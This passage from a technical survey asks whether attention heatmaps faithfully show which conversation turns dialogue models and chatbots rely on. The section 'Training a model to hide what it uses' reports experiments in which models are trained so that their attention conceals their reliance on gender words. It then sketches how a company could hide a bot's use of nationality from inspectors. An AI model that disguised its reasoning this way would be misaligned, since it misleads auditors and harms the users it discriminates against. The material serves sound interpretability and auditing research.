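| Full film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.905 (0.62) | 0.905 | 0.700 |

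On the full film reviews, the adversarial network was as accurate as the original, with almost completely different attention weights. On the diabetes notes it lost a lot of accuracy, though a version whose weights differed less from the original's (a divergence of 0.41) lost none. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that attention weights can be manipulated, but less easily than it seemed from searching for new weights one text at a time.

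They also take the poor results in the last column as a sign that ordinary weights contain something real that adversarial ones lack. That seems right about the task, since ordinary weights evidently pick out words that help predict the label. The results are weaker evidence about how the original network reached its predictions, because the simpler model can use only what the weights select, whereas the recurrent network may have moved information between words before applying attention.

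### Where the two sides disagree

The argument depends partly on whether an explanation has to be the only one possible. Jain and Wallace hold that a second heatmap undermines the first if it produces the same prediction. They allow that a text may contain several good reasons for a prediction, but say that the model should then highlight all of them. Wiegreffe and Pinter reply that attention offers an explanation, not "*the* explanation", so the existence of others doesn't make it false.

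Simple arithmetic supports Wiegreffe and Pinter here, because alternative weights are often easy to find. Take a booking network that reads 55 stored slots once, with vectors of 32 numbers. To leave every candidate's score unchanged, new weights must preserve the 32 numbers in the weighted sum of those vectors and still add up to 1. These 33 conditions on 55 weights leave at least 22 independent directions in which the weights can change without changing the reply. The trained network determines how far they can move in each direction, but some movement is always possible.

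The existence of another heatmap doesn't show that the model could do without the turns in the first one either. In the earlier example with three turns, weights of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 gave reply A a lead of 0.3. Weights of 0, 0.55 and 0.45 give exactly the same lead:

0 × 0 + 0.55 × 3 + 0.45 × (−3) = 0.3

The new heatmap leaves out the turn that had the most weight, but the model relies on that turn, since deleting it raises the probability of A from 57% to 73%. A search for adversarial weights adjusts all the other weights to compensate for its removal, whereas the trained model would redistribute its weight among the other turns in proportion to their existing weights.

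The other disagreement is over whether attention weights swapped in after training reveal anything about the trained model. Wiegreffe and Pinter say that "attention distribution is not a primitive", meaning that the network learned to compute its attention weights together with everything else. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, add that nobody would rely on swapped-in weights as an explanation, because the model doesn't produce them. Jain and Wallace themselves note that the trained attention layer might be unlikely to produce such weights.

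These objections count heavily against the adversarial search, but less against the shuffling. The part of the network that turns weights into an answer is also trained, and shuffling tests it. If 100 shuffles barely change the output, the answer can't depend much on which words got the most weight, so a heatmap explains that answer poorly. The equal-weights result on the news datasets supports the same conclusion. Wiegreffe and Pinter reasonably treat that result as grounds for leaving those datasets out of the debate, but someone who prints a heatmap for such a task without first trying equal weights is still likely to mislead readers.

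Training a second network avoids the objection to swapped-in weights, but the new heatmap describes a different model. One booking bot might learn to take the cuisine from the user's request, and another from the bot's own confirmation of it. They would give the same replies with different weights, and both heatmaps could be accurate. The adversarial networks do show that good predictions don't require any particular pattern of attention.

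Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Explainability for Large Language Models*, say the dispute has lasted mainly because there are no agreed ways to evaluate explanations. This applies especially to the correlation tests. Chaszczewicz reports later critics' objection that judging attention by its agreement with another measure assumes the other measure is nearly ideal. The objection is weaker for leave-one-out scores when the question is what the model relies on, because a removal test measures reliance directly, though it has problems of its own.

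### Training a model to hide what it uses

Pruthi and colleagues asked whether a developer could make a model's attention look innocent on purpose. They chose a set of words for each task, such as "he", "she" and "Ms.", and added a penalty to the training loss for putting weight on them:

−λ log(1 − share of attention on the chosen words)

The penalty is zero when these words get no attention and grows without limit as their share of attention approaches 1. The model can still use the words despite the penalty. In one task, the researchers labelled biographies as male or female based only on their pronouns. A recurrent network trained without the pronouns got only 63.3% right. Trained with them, it got everything right with or without the penalty, but the penalty reduced the pronouns' share of attention from 96.8% to less than a millionth of a percent.

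To find out how the networks stayed accurate with so little attention on the pronouns, Pruthi and colleagues set the remaining weight on them to zero. The recurrent network was still right more than 99% of the time, so its encoder must have copied the information into the vectors of neighbouring words. A simpler network without an encoder was 99.4% accurate with 3.4% of its attention on the pronouns, down from 99.2%, but its accuracy fell to about 50% when they removed that remaining weight. This network had made the pronouns' vectors much longer, so that a small weight could have a large effect.

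Setting weights to zero revealed the simpler network's reliance on the pronouns, which the heatmap did not show. It did not reveal this reliance in the recurrent network, where one would have to remove the pronouns from the text itself. This is a limitation of Serrano and Smith's method, which, as they point out, tests only whether attention reflects the importance of the vectors it combines, not of the original words.

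A more realistic task was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies. The researchers had skewed the data so that most surgeons were men and most other physicians were women. Hiding the gender words lowered a recurrent network's accuracy from 96.4% to 93.3%. With the penalty, attention on those words dropped from 50.3% to 0.08% and accuracy stayed at 96.4%.

Three graduate students then looked at 50 highlighted biographies from each version and judged whether gender had influenced the prediction. They answered yes for 66% of the biographies with ordinary attention and for none with penalized attention. They also rated the penalized highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 compared with 3.00 on a scale from 1 to 4). Highlights from the adversarial training of Wiegreffe and Pinter were rated 1.00, largely because they tended to fall on one uninformative word.

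The 66% isn't the true rate of influence. Hiding gender lowered accuracy by only about three points, so many individual predictions would probably have stayed the same without it. But "none" is certainly the wrong answer for a network that gains those points from gender words.

Hiding attention sometimes makes a model perform worse. When the task was to judge a film review with an unrelated sentence attached, a recurrent network's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 60.6% if its attention had to avoid the review. In English-to-German translation, Pruthi and colleagues cut the attention on the corresponding English words from 20.6% to 7.0% with little loss of quality, but cutting it to 1.1% lowered the quality score from 24.4 to 20.6. In tasks such as copying a sequence of words, some models penalized for attending to the right word put their weight one or two positions away from it. If a dialogue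 model did the same, someone reading its attention heatmap could easily mistake which turn it relied on.

Nobody penalized the booking bot's attention, so these experiments don't show that its heatmaps are deceptive. They do show that relying on the heatmaps partly means relying on the designers' good faith. A company could train a bot to use a customer's nationality while keeping the weight on that turn close to zero, and an inspector who saw only the heatmaps wouldn't know. With several hops, the company could also train the bot to read the turn in the first hop and carry the information forward in the query, where anyone who looked only at the last column would miss it.

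### Changing one hop changes the next

All of these experiments altered a single attention layer just before the output. In a memory network with several hops, the result of one hop goes into the query for the next, so changing the first hop's weights also changes the weights computed in later hops. The experimenter has to decide whether to freeze the later weights at their original values or let the network recompute them.

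Suppose we change the first-hop weight of each slot j by δⱼ. The second query then changes by

Δ = R Σⱼ δⱼ mⱼ

If the later weights are frozen, the only effect is that candidate y's score changes by Δ · w_y. If the network recomputes those weights, the raw score of every slot i in the second hop also changes by Δ · mᵢ. This changes the second hop's weights, which change the third query, and so on.

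An invented example shows how much can depend on this choice. A network with two hops has three sentences in memory: John took the milk, John moved to the hallway, and Sandra moved to the garden. The question is where the milk is, and the possible answers are the hallway and the garden. Neither the question nor the milk sentence favours either answer, while each of the other two sentences favours the place it mentions by 3. In the first hop, the sentences get weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The milk sentence adds "John" to the query, which raises the hallway sentence's raw score in the second hop by 5 times the milk sentence's first-hop weight.

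| Change | Second-hop weights (milk, hallway, garden) | Lead of "hallway" | Probability of "hallway" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.126, 0.858, 0.016 | 2.53 | 93% |
| Milk sentence set to zero in the first hop, second hop frozen | 0.126, 0.858, 0.016 | 2.53 | 93% |
| Milk sentence set to zero in the first hop, second hop recomputed | 0.800, 0.100, 0.100 | 0 | 50% |
| Milk sentence set to zero in the second hop only | 0, 0.982, 0.018 | 2.89 | 95% |

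The milk sentence seems irrelevant when we freeze the second hop, but it is indispensable when we recompute that hop, because without it nothing directs the network's attention to John. If we had tested only the last hop, as Serrano and Smith tested only the last attention layer, we would have concluded that the sentence slightly interferes with the answer.

Freezing the later attention weights and recomputing them are both valid, because they answer different questions. Freezing isolates what a read contributes directly to the reply, and recomputing adds the read's effect on later attention. Jain and Wallace held attention fixed when computing gradients but let the network compute new weights when they left out a word. Recomputing is usually the better way to test whether a model used a turn. It also partly answers the objection to swapped-in weights, because the trained network computes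 the later weights itself from the query it receives.

The choice also affects tests of particular explanations, such as Liu and Perez's claim that misleading information from earlier hops caused the wrong answer about the football. If we set the first read to zero but freeze the later weights, the test leaves out most of the harm that the misleading information is supposed to have done.

Freezing makes a search for adversarial weights almost meaningless in the booking bot, because the bot's final query depends only on each slot's total weight over all the hops. If we set every weight by hand and swap the first and last columns of the Paris heatmap, all 4,212 candidates keep exactly the same scores. The four turns with the booking details would then have 90% of the weight in the first hop and 52% in the last, which suggests that the bot gathered its facts quite differently. A search that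 could set the weights in every hop would find this alternative for any conversation, whatever the bot had learned.

We can avoid most of these difficulties by setting a slot's weight to zero in every hop and letting the network recompute the rest. The slot then can't affect the reply. For the booking bot, this is the same as deleting the turn from the history, as long as the other turns keep the artificial words that mark their positions. It isn't the same for a model with a recurrent encoder, because the neighbouring slots still contain traces of the turn.

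### Moving a retrieved attention map by hand

Seo, Lehrmann and colleagues (2017) ran a rare experiment of this kind on conversations, using a model that answers questions about pictures. In *Visual Reference Resolution using Attention Memory for Visual Dialog*, they generated pictures of sixteen coloured digits in a grid and three conversations about each picture, with ten questions per conversation. Many of the questions make sense only if you know the earlier ones. To answer "What is the color of the digit at the left of it?", for example, the model has to identify which digit "it" refers to.

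The model stores the attention map it used for each earlier question, which gives each region of the picture a weight. It stores each map with a key, a vector that summarizes the question, its context and the answer. When a new question arrives, the model compares it with the keys and computes an attention weight for each earlier turn, with a learned preference for recent ones. It averages the stored maps using these weights, then combines the result with a tentative map, computed from the new question and the history, to produce the final map.

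Seo and colleagues moved the bright region of the retrieved map by hand and had the model recompute the final map. In one example, the question is about the digit to the right of the previous one. When they moved the retrieved region elsewhere in the grid, the final map moved to the digit to the right of the new position. This is more informative than finding only that the output changed, because the explanation predicts where the final map should go. If the model treats the retrieved region as "it" and then steps to the right, moving that region should move the final map by the same amount.

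The edit changes what the model retrieved but does not change the weights over the earlier turns. It is therefore evidence that the model uses the retrieved location, but not that the turn with the largest weight supplied it. Testing the second claim would require moving weight from one turn to another and recomputing everything that follows.

Seo and colleagues also show only the new final maps, not the answers the model gives after the edit. The edit might only partly change the answer, because the encoded question and history and the retrieved key also feed directly into it. These other inputs seem to matter, since adding the encoded history to a version with the memory and the preference for recent turns raised accuracy from 90.1% to 96.4%. The memory clearly matters too, since a version with the encoded history but no memory of past maps reached only 79.7%.

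The paper shows only a few of these edits, all on the artificial grids, and doesn't report how often the final map moves as expected. A larger study could ask for the colour of the digit, move the retrieved region next to a digit of a different colour, and count how often the answer changes to match.

Such a study would also have to account for effects on later answers. After each answer, the model stores its final attention map for use in later questions, along with a key that includes the answer. An edit at the third question could therefore change the tenth answer, much as an edit to the first hop changes later hops. The experimenter would have to specify whether the model stores the edited map or the original.

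## What happens to the answer when turns are removed or scrambled

Removing or scrambling turns leaves the trained network unchanged, and it computes its own attention weights from the altered history. These experiments therefore avoid the objection to swapped-in weights. A worse answer can still be hard to interpret if the altered history is unlike anything in training.

### Ten ways to damage a history

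In *Do Neural Dialog Systems Use the Conversation History Effectively?*, Sankar, Subramanian and colleagues (2019) trained dialogue models on intact conversations and then altered the histories in ten ways at test time. For five of these, they kept only the last turn, dropped the first or the last turn, or shuffled or reversed the order of the turns. For the other five, they changed the words within every turn by dropping 30% of the words, all the nouns or all the verbs, or by shuffling or reversing the word order.

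They compared an LSTM (a recurrent network), an LSTM with attention over the history, and a small two-layer transformer. The conversations came from the full booking task, DailyDialog (everyday talk), Persona Chat (small talk between people playing assigned characters) and MutualFriends (pairs looking for a friend they have in common). The table shows the perplexity of the transcript's reply with the history intact, and how much four of the changes added to it.

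| Change to the history | Booking: LSTM | Booking: LSTM with attention | Booking: transformer | DailyDialog: LSTM | DailyDialog: LSTM with attention | DailyDialog: transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.28 | 1.06 | 1.07 | 32.90 | 29.65 | 28.73 |
| Only the last turn kept | +1.31 | +9.14 | +4.06 | +1.70 | +4.76 | +3.28 |
| Last turn dropped | +4.28 | +6.75 | +0.21 | +5.08 | +4.84 | +2.43 |
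| Turns shuffled | +43.61 | +41.21 | +0.38 | +3.35 | +2.54 | +0.82 |
| Words shuffled in every turn | +0.09 | +0.25 | 0.00 | +3.37 | +2.82 | +0.15 |

The same rise in perplexity can mean different things depending on where it starts. Dividing 1 by the perplexity gives the typical probability the model assigns to each correct word. When the booking turns are out of order, this probability falls from 94% to 2% for the attention LSTM and from 93% to 69% for the transformer, so even the transformer's perplexity rise of 0.38 is a substantial loss. Shuffling the words in DailyDialog leaves the transformer's probability at about 3.5%.

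The attention LSTM was the most sensitive model in 24 of the 40 combinations of a change and a dataset. When only the last turn remained, it lost more than the plain LSTM on all four datasets, with the largest gap on MutualFriends (32.13 compared with 1.44). This is good evidence that attention helps an LSTM use earlier turns. Sankar and colleagues say the same of transformers, but on Persona Chat the transformer lost less than the plain LSTM (1.90 compared with 3.27).

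The experiment deleted the first or last turn of every conversation regardless of its attention weight, and didn't compare the effect of the deletion with the weights. The results therefore don't show whether the weights identify the turns that the model used.

Sankar and colleagues conclude that the models are far from using all the information available to them. That seems right about word order, but a model that ignores word order may still depend heavily on the words themselves. In their example, a customer asks where to find a silk coat, and the attention LSTM replies "How much is it?" whether or not the words are in order. A person could probably also give that reply after reading the scrambled words. The booking bot of Bordes and colleagues stores each turn as a bag of words, so shuffling the words in a turn would change nothing, even if the bot relied completely on that turn.

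Perplexity can also hide a large effect on a few words, because it averages over the whole reply. Suppose the model gives every word in a ten-word reply a probability of 1. If the probability of one word, say the name of the restaurant, falls to 0.1, the perplexity only rises from 1 to 1.26.

Zhou, Li and Li (2021), in *Learning from Perturbations*, treated the insensitivity as a fault to correct. They rewarded a model for replies whose log-probability fell when they damaged the history, and penalized it when the fall was too small. On DailyDialog, the average rise in perplexity from damaging the history went from 2.71 to 3.69. But the training used the same kinds of damage as the test, so it more or less aimed at a higher score, and the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the model uses the content of earlier turns better.

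### What newer models lose

In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) shortened or deleted the histories of real chatbot conversations and had four models, including GPT-5.2, reply to the user's next message. They used GPT-5 to compare these replies with ones based on the full history. Deleting the whole history made replies much worse, but keeping only the latest exchange often gave replies of similar quality, partly because 36.4% of the users' later messages made sense on their own.

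Models can rely on earlier replies even when removing them leaves answer quality about the same. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary shortened the new replies by roughly a quarter, so the full text had clearly been affecting them. In one conversation, relying on an earlier reply made the answer worse. A user had asked for code that plotted data with one method, then asked for code that used another. The model carried over a setting from its previous answer that didn't belong in the new code, but wrote correct code when that answer was removed from the history.

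In *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, Şenol (2026) found the same kind of harm on 48 maths problems that a user reveals piece by piece. Removing the model's own earlier replies while keeping the user's messages raised GPT-4o-mini's success rate from 68.8% to 89.6% and Mistral-7B's from 6.3% to 35.4%. Llama-4 Scout also improved, but the gain was not statistically significant. With the full history, Mistral-7B tended to keep asking for more information after it had everything it needed.

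These experiments removed many turns at once. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) replaced only one turn at a time. They took 237 conversations in which a model had done worse than when it received the whole task in a single message. In each, they changed one of the model's earlier replies to "Acknowledged", replayed the user's later messages and had the model generate its later replies again. On average, replacing the reply made no difference to the final score at 57.6% of the positions tested, helped at 31.5% and hurt at 10.8%. The effect had almost no relation to how far back the reply was.

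Replacements helped so often partly because the chosen conversations had failed answers, which could only improve. Some of the changes may also be due to chance. Li and colleagues took the replacement with the largest effect in each of 60 conversations and repeated it twice, with settings that should make the output nearly repeatable. All three runs agreed in only 43 of the 60 conversations on whether the replacement helped, hurt or made no difference. A removal test on a large model therefore also needs repeated runs with nothing removed, to measure how much the answer varies on its own.

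### Tracing which memory cells a network reads

La Rosa, Capobianco and Nardi (2020), in *Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking*, came closer to testing the weights themselves. Their network, a simplified differentiable neural computer, processes a text word by word and can write to and read from a memory at every step. Each read gives every memory cell a weight, much as a hop does. The researchers stopped the network from overwriting cells so they could trace each cell's contents to a particular word.

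The network had to choose between two endings for a four-sentence story. While it processed the chosen ending, the researchers recorded the ten cells with the largest weights at each step and counted how many came from each sentence. They called the sentence with the most reads the best explanation and the one with the fewest the worst. Then they gave the network a single sentence in place of the story and checked whether it chose the same ending.

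| Sentence that the network received | Same ending as with the full story |
|---|---|
| Most reads | 63.8% |
| Random | 55.6% |
| Fewest reads | 53.6% |

This tests sufficiency, meaning whether the highlighted part is enough to reproduce the answer. The reads carry some information, since the most-read sentence reproduces the network's choice about eight percentage points more often than a random one. But 63.8% is a modest result, because a coin toss would match the choice half the time. La Rosa and colleagues call these sentences prime implicants, which in logic are minimal sets of conditions that guarantee a result. These sentences don't guarantee the network's choice, since they fail to reproduce it in more than a third of stories.

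In an untrained network, the most-read and least-read sentences reproduced about the same share of choices (56.0% and 55.4%), so the gap comes from what the network learns. In a network trained on shuffled labels, the order reversed, with the least-read sentence reproducing 62.8% of choices and the most-read 51.8%. The researchers suggest that this network had learned to choose the ending least similar to what it read from memory. Someone who trusted its read weights would have picked the wrong sentence.

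The paper's abstract also says that removing the traced sentences changes the prediction, which would make them necessary, but its tables cover only sufficiency. The researchers' follow-up, *A Discussion about Explainable Inference on Sequential Data via Memory-Tracking* (2021), gives one example relevant to necessity. In the story, a woman meets a boy through an online game, they talk every day and fall in love, and they finally meet and get on well. The network gives the happy ending a probability of 89%.

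| Sentence that the researchers rewrote | Share of reads | Probability of the happy ending |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 89% |
| She met a nice boy | 21% | 89% |
| They talked every day and fell in love | 36% | 78% |
| They met in person and hit it off | 39% | 61% |
| Both of the last two | 75% | 37% |

A sentence with a fifth of the reads had no effect when the researchers rewrote it, and the network changed its choice only when they rewrote both of the others. Judging by changed choices alone, each of those two sentences would seem unnecessary. But rewriting one lowered the log-odds by 0.84, rewriting the other lowered them by 1.65, and rewriting both lowered them by 2.62, which is close to the sum. The two sentences therefore supported the ending more or less independently, and the choice changed when the total crossed zero. It's better to record changes in log-probability or log-odds than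 to count changed answers, because the count misses effects too small to change the choice.

The rewritten sentences also add new evidence. "They never met in person" counts against a happy ending, so the drop may be larger than if the researchers had deleted the original sentence.

### A method for dialogue replies

Tuan, Pryor and colleagues (2021), in *Local Explanation of Dialogue Response Generation*, built a removal method specifically for dialogue. It gives a score to every pair of an input word and a reply word. To find the score of input word xᵢ for reply word yⱼ, it removes random sets of input words and compares the results with and without xᵢ:

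Φᵢⱼ = average of [log P(yⱼ | remaining words and xᵢ) − log P(yⱼ | remaining words)]

The model also receives the earlier words of the reply each time. The formula resembles the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that divides a group's earnings according to what each member adds to different combinations of the others. The same calculation would work for turns.

The method explains the probability the model assigns to a human-written reply, so it can show which words made that reply more or less likely, but not why the model generated a different one. Using the model's reply in the formula instead can fix this.

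Tuan and colleagues tested their method on two language models trained on DailyDialog. They removed the highest-scoring words to see how much the perplexity rose (necessity), and kept only those words to see how low it stayed (sufficiency). Their method did better than the other removal-based methods, beating the most similar one by 12.8% on necessity and 5.1% on sufficiency. It's not surprising that a removal-based method does well on removal-based tests, so the user study is more informative. In that study, people saw only the highest-scoring 20% of the words in a message and had to pick the real reply from four candidates.

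| How the researchers chose the words | Correct replies |
|---|---|
| Attention | 34.75% |
| At random | 36.15% |
| Gradient | 42.52% |
| Shapley value (simplified) | 53.65% |
| Tuan and colleagues' method | 56.03% |

Words with high attention weights helped people no more than random words did. The study measured what people can infer from the words, not what the model did with them, so it doesn't directly test faithfulness. But it is evidence against the idea that attention at least gives people the gist of what a reply responds to.

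### The case for saliency methods

Removing parts of the input is one of several saliency methods, which estimate how much each part matters to a given output. Bastings and Filippova argue that developers who want to know this should use saliency methods instead of attention, mainly because these methods cover the whole computation from the input words to the output. An attention weight describes only one step, and by then the vectors may already contain information from other words. They also find it odd that researchers test attention by comparing it with gradients when they could just use the gradients.

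Gradients are almost as easy to compute as attention weights, needing one forward and one backward pass through the network. The gradient alone measures only how sensitive the output is to an input. Multiplying it by the input vector estimates what that input contributed. Integrated gradients average the gradient over a series of inputs between a blank baseline and the real one, because the gradient at the real input can be close to zero when the model is already confident. Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output score and works backwards, dividing it among the inputs of each layer in turn.

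Applying gradient times input to a one-hop booking bot shows what it adds. Let vᵢ be how strongly slot i's value vector favours reply A over reply B, sᵢ the slot's raw score before the softmax, and V = Σⱼ pⱼvⱼ the history's total contribution to A's lead. The result for slot i is

pᵢvᵢ + pᵢsᵢ(vᵢ − V)

The part before the plus sign is the slot's weight times its match, which is its own contribution to the lead. The rest estimates the effect of the slot drawing weight away from the others.

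The formula also has a weak point. Adding the same number to every raw score leaves the weights, and therefore the reply, unchanged, but it changes sᵢ and with it the saliency of every slot whose vᵢ differs from V. Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that some saliency methods give unreliable or unintuitive results. They also think that a list of separate scores can explain a model only in a narrow sense, because it leaves out how the inputs work together. They don't endorse any particular method. They show that saliency methods address the developer's question, which is a good reason to prefer them, but each method still needs testing.

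### Where removal tests go wrong

#### Unnatural histories

The booking results of Sankar and colleagues show the trouble with altered inputs. Shuffling the turns hurt the attention LSTM more than four times as much as deleting every turn except the last, although shuffling deletes nothing. Most of the 41-point rise from shuffling therefore can't measure how much useful information the order contained, because the unfamiliar order must have misled the model.

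Memory networks can be just as fragile. In *Challenging Neural Dialogue Models with Natural Data*, Shalyminov, Eshghi and Lemon (2017) added hesitations, restarts and corrections to the booking conversations, such as "with french oh no spanish food". A one-hop memory network trained on the clean conversations got every database query right on those, but 28% right on the altered ones, even though they still contained the details it needed. Training on the same number of altered conversations raised this to 53%, and training on 100,000 raised it to 80.5%, so much of the original drop came from unfamiliar wording.

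Removing a turn that contains nothing important could produce a similar drop. Developers could train the network with random turns missing so that gaps become familiar, but they would then be testing a different network from the one that produced the heatmap. They could instead fill the gap with something neutral, such as Li and colleagues' "Acknowledged" or the deletion marker in *LOTAPO* (2026), which scores a search agent's steps by the change in the right answer's likelihood. The replacement's length seems to matter little. When Li and colleagues replaced all of a model's earlier replies in 264 conversations, the average gain was 0.069 with the short phrase and 0.068 when they repeated it to match the original lengths.

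#### Repeated information

In *TPBench*, Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) measured the effect of repeated information in a conversation. They took conversations from the SGD and MultiWOZ collections in which users change a detail, such as a price or departure time, and asked an 8-billion-parameter Llama model for the current value.

| Turns deleted | Right answers, SGD | Right answers, MultiWOZ |
|---|---|---|
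| One irrelevant turn from the same speaker | 67.2% | 80.1% |
| The turn in which the user makes the change | 50.8% | 39.1% |
| That turn and every other turn that states the new value | 7.0% | 1.9% |

On SGD, deleting the user's turn lowers performance by 16 percentage points, and deleting every statement of the value lowers it by 60. A test that removed one turn at a time would therefore greatly underestimate how much the model relies on statements of the value. Deleting an irrelevant turn is a useful control because it shows the effect of the gap alone.

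The repetition need not be word for word, since an assistant's turn often condenses several earlier ones. *Tokengeist* (2026) reports that methods which score a whole transcript at once find only 11–38% of the sources behind a passage in a model's answer. Tracing the answer to the turns it drew on, then tracing those turns in the same way, finds 82–94%.

#### Turns that matter together

If two turns together add 4 to a reply's log-probability, the result of removing one turn at a time depends on how the two combine to produce that total. The last column averages what a turn adds with and without the other one present, as the Shapley value does.

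| How the turns combine | Loss from deleting one | Loss from deleting both | Averaged score of each turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Each adds half | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Both are necessary | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Deleting one turn at a time shows no effect when either turn is enough, and counts the same drop of 4 twice when both are necessary. Averaging divides the credit sensibly but gives the same scores in all three cases, so it hides how the turns combine. Finding that out requires deleting them both separately and together.

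Gradient times input can also detect repetition that single deletions miss. If two identical slots share all the weight in a one-hop network and each favours reply A by 3, then V is also 3 and each slot gets a score of 1.5, but deleting either slot leaves A's lead at 3.

### How to check a heatmap

Here is one way to check whether a heatmap from the booking bot reflects what the bot relied on.

1. Take the reply y that the bot actually gave and record its log-probability with the full history H.
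2. Delete one stored turn, let the network recompute every hop, and record Δᵢ = log P(y | H) − log P(y | H without turn i). Restore the turn and repeat for each of the others.
3. Rank the turns by the size of Δᵢ, ignoring its sign, and by attention weight.
4. Calculate Kendall's τ between the two rankings.
5. Repeat this for many conversations, and for several networks trained from different random starting points.

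To remove a turn, the experimenter has to delete its slot entirely, because a slot whose vector is set to zero has a raw score of 0 and still takes a share of the softmax. The remaining turns should keep their position markers. The experimenter also has to decide in advance whether to rank turns by their total weight over all the hops or by the last hop alone, since choosing afterwards makes it easy to pick whichever result looks better.

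The sign of Δᵢ is worth examining separately, as the earlier three-turn example showed. If the model assigns its reply a probability close to 1, log-probabilities will barely change, and the reply's margin over the second most likely reply is a better measure.

The last step matters because one conversation is weak evidence. Five turns can be ranked in 120 orders, and 14 of them agree with a given ranking at a τ of 0.6 or more, so a heatmap that ranked the turns at random would reach that level about 12% of the time. In long conversations, dozens of turns with almost no effect add noise to the ranking. It would help to report how often the turn with the most attention weight also has the largest effect.

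The attention ranking should also be compared with other rankings of the turns, such as by recency, by similarity to the latest utterance, and by attention weight multiplied by that similarity. If similarity agrees with the removal test as well as attention does, a developer learns nothing more from the heatmap than from a simple comparison of words. To account for repeated information, all the turns that mention the same detail should be deleted together, with the deletion of an equal number of irrelevant turns as a control.

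No one appears to have published this comparison for a dialogue memory with several hops. Jain and Wallace compared attention with leave-one-out scores, but for single words in networks that read their input once. The closest test on conversations is by Li and colleagues, who measured how much attention Qwen3-14B gave to each reply they replaced. The amount of attention didn't distinguish replacements that improved the final answer from those that made no difference. However, they compared the weights with task scores rather than with the probability of a particular reply, and their model is a transformer with many layers.

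Removing stored lines one at a time takes too little computation to be an obstacle for the booking bot of Bordes and colleagues. Checking one reply in a full conversation takes about 56 runs of a very small network, one for each line removed and one with nothing removed.

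## Attention to earlier turns in large language models

A current chatbot usually has no separate memory for earlier turns. The whole conversation is split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and goes into the input of a transformer. The input starts with the system prompt, the instructions that an operator puts before the first turn. For each new token of its reply, the model computes attention weights over all the tokens so far. One can still add up the weights on each turn and plot the sums as a heatmap, but they are much harder to interpret than the booking bot's weights.

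### Hundreds of heads and a changing memory

A transformer's layers are roughly comparable to the booking bot's hops, and each layer contains several attention heads. Llama-3.2-1B, a small model by current standards, has 16 layers of 32 heads, or 512 heads in total. In a conversation of 2,000 tokens, it computes about a million weights (512 × 2,000) for every token of its reply. A three-hop booking bot with 55 stored lines computes 165 weights for its whole reply. A million weights are too many to read, so researchers pick a head or take an average. The choice matters because, in the tests on long chat histories, a few selected heads located the labelled evidence better than all the heads together.

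Each layer updates the vector h at the current position in roughly this way:

new h = old h + what the layer's heads read + what a feed-forward network adds

The feed-forward network works on each position separately, so only the attention heads move information between positions. The vector at each position accumulates the heads' outputs, much like the booking bot's query. The booking bot's slots keep the same vectors through all three hops, but a transformer updates the vector at every position in every layer. By the middle layers, the vectors for the latest turn may contain a good deal of information from earlier turns.

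Suppose a system prompt tells a chatbot to answer in French, and the chatbot has already given five French answers. An attention head that helps produce the sixth could attend mainly to the instruction, to the five earlier answers, or to a word in the latest question whose vector picked up the instruction a few layers earlier. In the last two cases, the head's heatmap would show almost no weight on the system prompt, even though the prompt is the reason the answer is in French.

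### Attention sinks

Some tokens get a lot of attention but contribute very little. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, demonstrated this with BERT, an older transformer that learned to fill in missing words. They wrote the output of one head as

y = Σⱼ αⱼ f(xⱼ)

where αⱼ is the weight of token j and f(xⱼ) is its value vector. This has the same form as the booking bot's weighted sum. They then measured each token's contribution by the length of its weighted vector, αⱼ‖f(xⱼ)‖.

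In 992 Wikipedia passages, very large attention weights went to punctuation, the marker that opens the input, and the separators that mark the end of a paragraph. These tokens generally contributed little. The more weight a separator received, the shorter its value vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). The correlation was −0.25 for commas and full stops and close to zero for other words.

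The softmax is a likely reason. It makes every head distribute a total weight of 1, even when the text contains nothing useful for that head. If the head puts the weight on a token with a very short value vector, the token adds almost nothing to the head's output. This would also explain why changing the weights on separators hardly affected BERT's predictions in earlier research.

Common words also had shorter value vectors than rare ones (a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's frequency rank and its vector's length), but their attention weights showed no such pattern. A heatmap of the weights would therefore not show that BERT discounts words like "the" and "of".

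In models that generate text from left to right, the start of the text often acts as an attention sink, meaning it receives a lot of weight whatever it contains. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, saw this while measuring how average attention falls with distance in three small models. At exactly 100 tokens back, the average was between 9 and 29 times its value at 95 tokens back, because their sampling could include the first token at that distance. They excluded that distance from their analysis. They didn't measure value vectors, so we can't tell from the jump whether the first token contributes little despite its weight.

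The system prompt comes at the start of the text, so some of the attention weight on it may be due to its position. Multiplying each token's weight by the length of its value vector would help to check this, but it can't show whether two tokens in the same turn cancel each other out. The score for a whole turn should therefore be the length of the sum of its weighted value vectors. Even that score describes only one head, and earlier layers have already mixed information from different tokens into the vectors that head uses.

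### Drifting away from the system prompt

Chatbots sometimes stop following their system prompt as a conversation goes on, and falling attention to the prompt is a plausible explanation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of the same chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight rounds. In each round, they also replaced the partner's message with a test question and had a short program score the answer between 0 and 1. If the instruction was to reply in French, for example, the score was a language detector's confidence that the answer was French.

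They ran 200 such conversations with the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. Its scores fell considerably within the eight rounds, and it also gradually began to follow its partner's instruction. GPT-3.5 followed its prompt better, but its scores still fell by about 10%.

To measure attention, they added up the weights on all the tokens of the system prompt:

π(t) = Σᵢ α_{t,i}, for every token i in the system prompt

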